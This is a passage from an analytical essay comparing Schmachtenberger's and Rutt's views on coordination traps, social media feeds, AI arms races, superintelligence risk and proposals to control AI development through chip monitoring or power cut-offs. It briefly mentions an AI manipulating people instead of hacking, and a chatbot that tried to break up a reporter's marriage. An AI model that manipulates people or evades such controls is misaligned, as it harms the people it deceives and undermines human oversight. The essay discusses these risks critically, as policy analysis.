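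He then offered a thought experiment in which a fairly small number of people would build a complete society where nobody could get ahead at the expense of the whole. With open accounts and shared resources, its members would have no reason to lie to one another or hoard information, so they would solve problems faster than outsiders. They would export the solutions, and hostile countries would come to depend on them. They would also publish their social methods for anyone to copy. More cautious people would join once they had seen the society work.

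This is meant to escape the power ratchet, in which rivals copy every useful invention and turn it against each other. Schmachtenberger claims that a better way of cooperating is the one invention nobody can turn into a weapon, because whoever adopts it loses the motive to fight. That seems wrong, because armies depend on cooperation among their own soldiers, and he told The Jim Rutt Show in 2021 that beliefs which bind large groups together for war have tended to win out. A group can be honest and generous among its own members and ruthless to everyone else. Outsiders could also use the new society's medicines or machines without adopting its values. His own examples of peaceful cultures that warlike neighbours destroyed also count against an undefended model society.

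Rutt liked the idea and suggested adding a network effect, in which each new member makes membership more valuable to the rest, as with telephones. Members would trade with outsiders and avoid challenging them directly, but new members would have to accept rules that quietly undermined the old order, such as treating every other member as a peer.

Rutt's suggestion helps to explain how a successful Game B might spread, but the original group had trouble with the stage before that. Suppose joining costs a person *c* a year in lost income and each existing member adds a benefit of *b*. Joining pays only when there are more than *c*/*b* members. If the cost is $20,000 and each member adds $10, the threshold is 2,000 people. Beyond it the society could grow quickly, but the first 2,000 have to join at a loss. Game A also has network effects, and it has billions of members. A model society could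 still lower the cost of joining by starting small and offering only a few services at first.

### Better citizens or better institutions?

By 2020 Schmachtenberger was putting more weight on education. In 2019 he predicted that China's surveillance system would eventually fail because it would stifle innovation. A year later he warned that autocracies might dominate the century, since they can plan for decades while each American party undoes the other's work. He thought democracy could compete only if large numbers of citizens reasoned well together. He told Rutt that people must either bring about a new cultural enlightenment or start designing the autocracy they would prefer to live under.

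As evidence, he said that Athens and the United States became self-governing after periods in which people valued logic, debate and emotional self-control. He compared an educated public to a bodybuilder's muscle, which wastes away without constant work. The historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. Most adults in Athens had no vote, and mass schooling in America largely came after the republic was founded. Massachusetts was the first state to make school attendance compulsory, in 1852. He also said in 2021 that George Washington had made it the federal government's first aim to teach every citizen the science of government. But in his 1796 address to Congress, Washington gave that as a main purpose of a national university he was proposing.

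Rutt cited himself as an example of why schooling would not be enough, since he read a great deal and still did not feel competent to judge many public questions. He followed Hanzi Freinacht, a writer on political theory, in distinguishing people's capacity for complex thought, which changes only slightly in a generation, from a society's "code", or institutions, which can change very quickly. The French and Russian revolutions changed the code within a few years, though Rutt added that the results were not always better.

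This was why Rutt favoured liquid democracy. He might give his vote on defence to an uncle who had been an Air Force colonel, who could pass it on to someone even better informed, but keep his vote on whether to invade Iraq. Voters would not have to master thirty subjects, but they would still have to choose whom to trust, which Rutt conceded had also become hard.

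## How does AI multiply the danger, and where do the two men differ?

AI comes up in all three conversations. Both men said the AI that decides what each person sees on Facebook or YouTube is partly why the public has difficulty knowing whom to trust. Schmachtenberger also cited AI weapons as an example of a race that nobody can leave.

### Feeds and outrage

A search can return a billion results, so a program has to choose among them. In Civilization Emerging's transcript of the 2020 conversation, Schmachtenberger says Facebook's program records what a user clicks on, shares and hovers over, then shows more of whatever kept that user on the site. People who remember what they had planned to do that day log off, so the program favours posts that frighten them, anger them or confirm what they already believe. Users become more certain of their views and have less news in common. Political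 groups and foreign governments can then push people further in the direction they were already going.

Rutt agreed, and blamed the switch to advertising revenue, which he dated to 2004 or 2005 in one conversation and to about 2006 in the next. He pointed out that tools built to sell someone an unnecessary stereo work just as well for propaganda. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2021, he also complained that Facebook, a private company, was now deciding which topics were out of bounds on a platform whose 2.2 billion users, by his count, made it the world's public square.

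Schmachtenberger sees causes beyond advertising, which Rutt's advertising tax would not address. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7* he says that true information gives its owner an advantage, so companies keep trade secrets and governments classify documents. They also gain by misleading rivals who might work out the truth. Even intelligence agencies that serve the same country compete for budget, and officials in one agency may want the same promotion. A Facebook that charged $10 a month would still carry lies from people with a reason to tell them. The two explanations are largely compatible, since Rutt's covers why falsehoods spread and Schmachtenberger's covers why people produce them.

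The evidence on feeds is mixed. Rutt said that fake news spreads five or six times farther than true news. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found something close to this on Twitter, where true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The evidence that feeds cause polarization is weaker. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in chronological order for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the sites, as both men would have expected, but they became no less polarized. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, and most of the users' friends still had the usual feeds, but the result counts against the idea that the ranking of posts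 causes most of the harm.

Poor sensemaking makes races harder to stop because a truce depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. Without a shared account of events, the two sides can't agree on who broke the truce.

### AI weapons and Elon Musk

Schmachtenberger told Rutt in 2019 that once one country makes AI weapons, the others have to make them or lose by default. In 2021 he added that speed makes this race worse than earlier ones. Arms races with bows were slow and those with cannons somewhat faster, but a race with AI weapons might kill everyone before anyone could stop it.

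The earlier example of the two firms shows why speed matters. The truce held because a firm that broke it gained one unit at once but lost one in every later year. Suppose a firm values each year at 90% of the year before, but sees only a 50% chance each year that a beaten rival remains able to retaliate. Its expected losses add up to 0.45 + 0.45² + …, or about 0.82. That is less than the one unit it gains, so it breaks the truce.

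But the claim that nobody can leave an arms race is too strong. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and an international ban followed in 1972. Schmachtenberger is right to worry about cheating, though, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its own programme.

Schmachtenberger gave Rutt the example of Elon Musk, whom he called one of the most powerful people alive. As Schmachtenberger told it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work alarmed Musk about AI, and Musk helped create OpenAI in response. Musk spent years warning people, then told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had more or less given up on preventing the danger. Schmachtenberger asked who could get out of the trap if Musk couldn't.

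Musk's later behaviour fits this story, but it also fits a simpler one in which he wanted to own a leading AI company. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models, and he also launched his own AI company, xAI. Anyone who says a race is unstoppable has a convenient excuse for joining it. Schmachtenberger made much the same point in 2023, when he described developers who tell themselves that they are the ethical ones and so should build powerful AI first.

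### Rutt's three kinds of AI risk

In spring 2023, 17 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Rutt recorded a second interview about AI with Forrest Landry. Rutt thought the press was confusing different dangers, and on The Jim Rutt Show he sorted them into three kinds.

The best-known AI risk is runaway superintelligence. Rutt imagined a machine 1.1 times as smart as a person that is used to design its successor. Six hours later it is a billion times smarter than people, and by the end of the afternoon it has killed them. He was exaggerating for effect, since the machine's intelligence would have to double about every 12 minutes. But he was glad that people were working on the problem, and he thought the speed mattered more for tactics than for the final outcome.

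Rutt expected trouble much earlier from people misusing narrow AI, meaning programs that are good at particular tasks. A police state could use such software to recognize faces, track where everyone is and send an officer to harass anybody with a 25% chance of joining a demonstration. None of this requires a machine that thinks like a person. Rutt also worried about advertising copy too persuasive to resist, though he didn't know whether that was possible.

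The remaining danger is acceleration. Companies and governments are already in multipolar traps, and AI helps them do the same harmful things faster. This can happen without malice or superintelligence. If every fishing fleet uses AI to find fish, the fish run out sooner, even though each fleet is making a legal and sensible business decision. Acceleration is also the hardest of the three dangers to regulate, because there is no obvious act to forbid.

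Landry took this further and predicted that machines would eventually produce more machines for their own sake, in conditions that no living thing could survive. Rutt was not convinced. He guessed that the world's chip factories would fit into less than 100 square miles and its data centres into perhaps 1,000, whereas farming had done most of the damage to nature. He suggested limiting energy use to 4,000 watts per person, roughly the level in Portugal. For eight billion people that comes to 32 trillion watts, well above the world's current use of about 20 trillion, so the limit would help the climate only if the energy were clean, as Rutt assumed. The limit's advantage is that, with the total fixed, more efficient machines could not lead people to use more energy overall. Rutt conceded that getting everyone to accept it was itself a collective action problem.

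### Schmachtenberger on AI as an accelerant

Schmachtenberger gave his fullest account of AI to Nate Hagens in May 2023 on The Great Simplification, in the episode *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*. He said that ordinary AI speeds up and worsens every danger in the metacrisis, which is close to Rutt's acceleration risk. A superintelligence with its own goals would add another danger.

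His reason is that AI combines with other technologies more readily than any earlier invention. AI can improve drones, drugs, propaganda and the chips that run AI, whereas owning a nuclear weapon doesn't help anyone build a better drone. Whoever develops AI for a good purpose also makes it easier for everybody else to use for a bad one. There is good evidence for his example of drug discovery. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, changed a program that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it looked for them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making them is a large part of the difficulty.

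His environmental argument depends on the Jevons paradox. If AI lowers the cost of mining, companies will open mines that were not worth opening before. Hagens supported this with figures that energy efficiency had risen 36% since 1990 while energy use had risen 63%. Those figures imply that the world economy grew to about 2.2 times its 1990 size (1.36 × 1.63). They show that the economy grew faster than energy efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth, which is what the paradox requires.

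Schmachtenberger's argument about safety research is stronger. A company that concentrates on a product's benefits launches first, wins the users and has money left for lobbying. A more careful company spends its time and money looking for dangers, and if it concludes that nobody should build the product, it has nothing to sell. His example was OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit concerned with safety and ended up racing its competitors. He wrongly called it a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was only a major investor. But the pressure was real, and he noted that Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, soon took $300 million from Google and faced the same competition.

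Schmachtenberger draws a much stronger conclusion from this than Rutt does. He told Hagens that nobody can safely build ever more general AI within capitalism or among competing countries, because the AI will serve its owners' narrow goals. The builders would need to aim at the thriving of all life, forever, and even then he said only that it could "possibly" work. No list of goals would be enough, since anything left off the list could be sacrificed to advance the goals on it. His warning about giving a very powerful machine a list of targets is fair, but his standard for who may build AI rules out every organization that exists, and probably any that could.

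The two men also differ on economic planning. Rutt suggested to Landry that AI might make social ownership of industry workable. The economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that central planners could not work out what an economy should produce, and Rutt thought computers might now be able to. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that a central AI running the economy might account for every externality but would give unchecked power to whoever captured it. He wants a "third attractor", a future where AI helps large numbers of people decide things together and which avoids both catastrophe and this sort of dystopia. He was not replying to Rutt, but his objection applies to Rutt's suggestion, which included no checks on power even though Rutt wanted them everywhere else.

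### Rutt's doubts about a treaty

In October 2025 Rutt interviewed Nate Soares (*EP 327*), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Rutt stressed that he had signed the 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He had been arguing about the subject since 2009, when he told Yudkowsky at the institute's group house that an AI would not need to break into computers, since he had found as a phone hacker in the 1970s that it was remarkably easy to talk people into things.

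Rutt doubted some of Soares's case. Soares said that companies grow AI models instead of designing them. Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, and when a model goes wrong, nobody can find the faulty line of code. Rutt replied that researchers had begun to find the parts of a model involved in manipulation, though he conceded that their understanding might have gone only "from zero to two". Soares answered that models were growing faster than researchers' understanding of them, and that nobody could yet explain why a much smaller Microsoft chatbot had once tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Rutt suggested that Soares's institute define how much understanding would reduce its concern. It was a good idea, but Rutt changed the subject before Soares could respond.

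Soares wants a treaty that bans the race to superintelligence. An international body would monitor specialized AI chips and limit the size of training runs, and governments would ban much of the research into making AI smarter than people. Anyone with more than about eight top-end chips in one place, worth over $100,000, might have to show what they were for. Rutt said many Americans would call this tyranny. Soares replied that governments already stop people from enriching uranium at home, and hardly anyone feels oppressed by this.

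Rutt tentatively concluded that the treaty would be a mistake, mainly because it would probably fail. He saw two linked races, one between companies for money and the other between countries for power. Since Prussia beat France in the war of 1870, he said, the side with better technology and a stronger economy has tended to win. Governments therefore want companies to go faster, but the treaty would require governments to restrain them. He also feared that a doomed campaign would distract people from nearer dangers, such as someone using AI to design a disease.

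Soares replied that politicians who learn how powerful AI could become start to worry about both. He added that anyone who thinks a ban would be good should say so before offering alternatives. That seems right, because Rutt's prediction is partly self-fulfilling. A treaty will fail if everyone who would welcome it keeps quiet because they expect it to fail.

Rutt's alternative was a "priesthood of the power supply". Its members would supervise every plant able to generate a megawatt and the electricity for any site with more than eight top-end chips. If they saw something dangerous, they could cut a data centre's network connections and then, if necessary, the power to a region or the whole world. Rutt thought companies and countries would be more likely to agree to this because they could keep competing in the meantime. Soares thought the plan even less likely to work than a treaty.

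A government that refused to let foreigners count its chips would probably also refuse to let them switch off its power stations. The plan also does nothing about acceleration, the danger Rutt described in 2023, because a race that gradually gets worse gives the priests no moment at which to act. In the same interview, Rutt said that about ten years earlier he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had calculated that a different type of AI might reach human level on a thousand ordinary processor cores, using less than a megawatt. If so, it could run without the special chips that both proposals rely on monitoring. Soares's treaty is at least meant to deal with this by restricting the research.

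### Could the rivals agree to slow down?

On The Great Simplification in 2023, Schmachtenberger said that the way out of a multipolar trap is an agreement. His example was the Sabbath. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead and the rest have to do the same, but a rule that everyone stops for a day lets them all rest without falling behind. He hoped that enough people in AI would agree to slow down, and said that without such restraint human history would be near its end. He admitted that the prospects looked poor, because no country could be sure that its rivals weren't continuing in secret.

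Schmachtenberger was speaking more than two years before Rutt's interview with Soares, so this doesn't show that he would support that treaty. Still, the two men had nearly swapped positions. In 2019 Rutt argued, at least as a skeptic, that rules could tame competition, and Schmachtenberger called this impossible because of multipolar traps. By 2025 Rutt was citing those traps as a reason not to seek a treaty, while Schmachtenberger had said that survival depended on an agreement.

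Whether an agreement can hold depends partly on how dangerous the competitors think the race is. In the table of the two firms, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint is worth 3. Suppose racing also brings a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*), which is less than 3 once *p* exceeds 25%. Above that level neither firm gains by breaking a truce, although each may still race if it expects the other to. This supports Soares's view that persuading leaders of the danger could change the game itself. But he said that the heads of AI companies had put the risk of catastrophe at between 2% and 25%. At 2%, racing alone is still worth 3.92, so a single confident optimist can keep the race going.

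*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about how governments and companies develop advanced AI. Races repeatedly made the world in the game less stable, but international agreements also kept emerging. This counts against the idea that competitors can't stop, though the agreements proved difficult to keep. The players had no real money or lives at stake, and the designers had decided how the technology could develop. The evidence comes from the experience of the people who ran the sessions, not from a controlled experiment. Games like this can show how a deal might form or break down, but not how likely either is.
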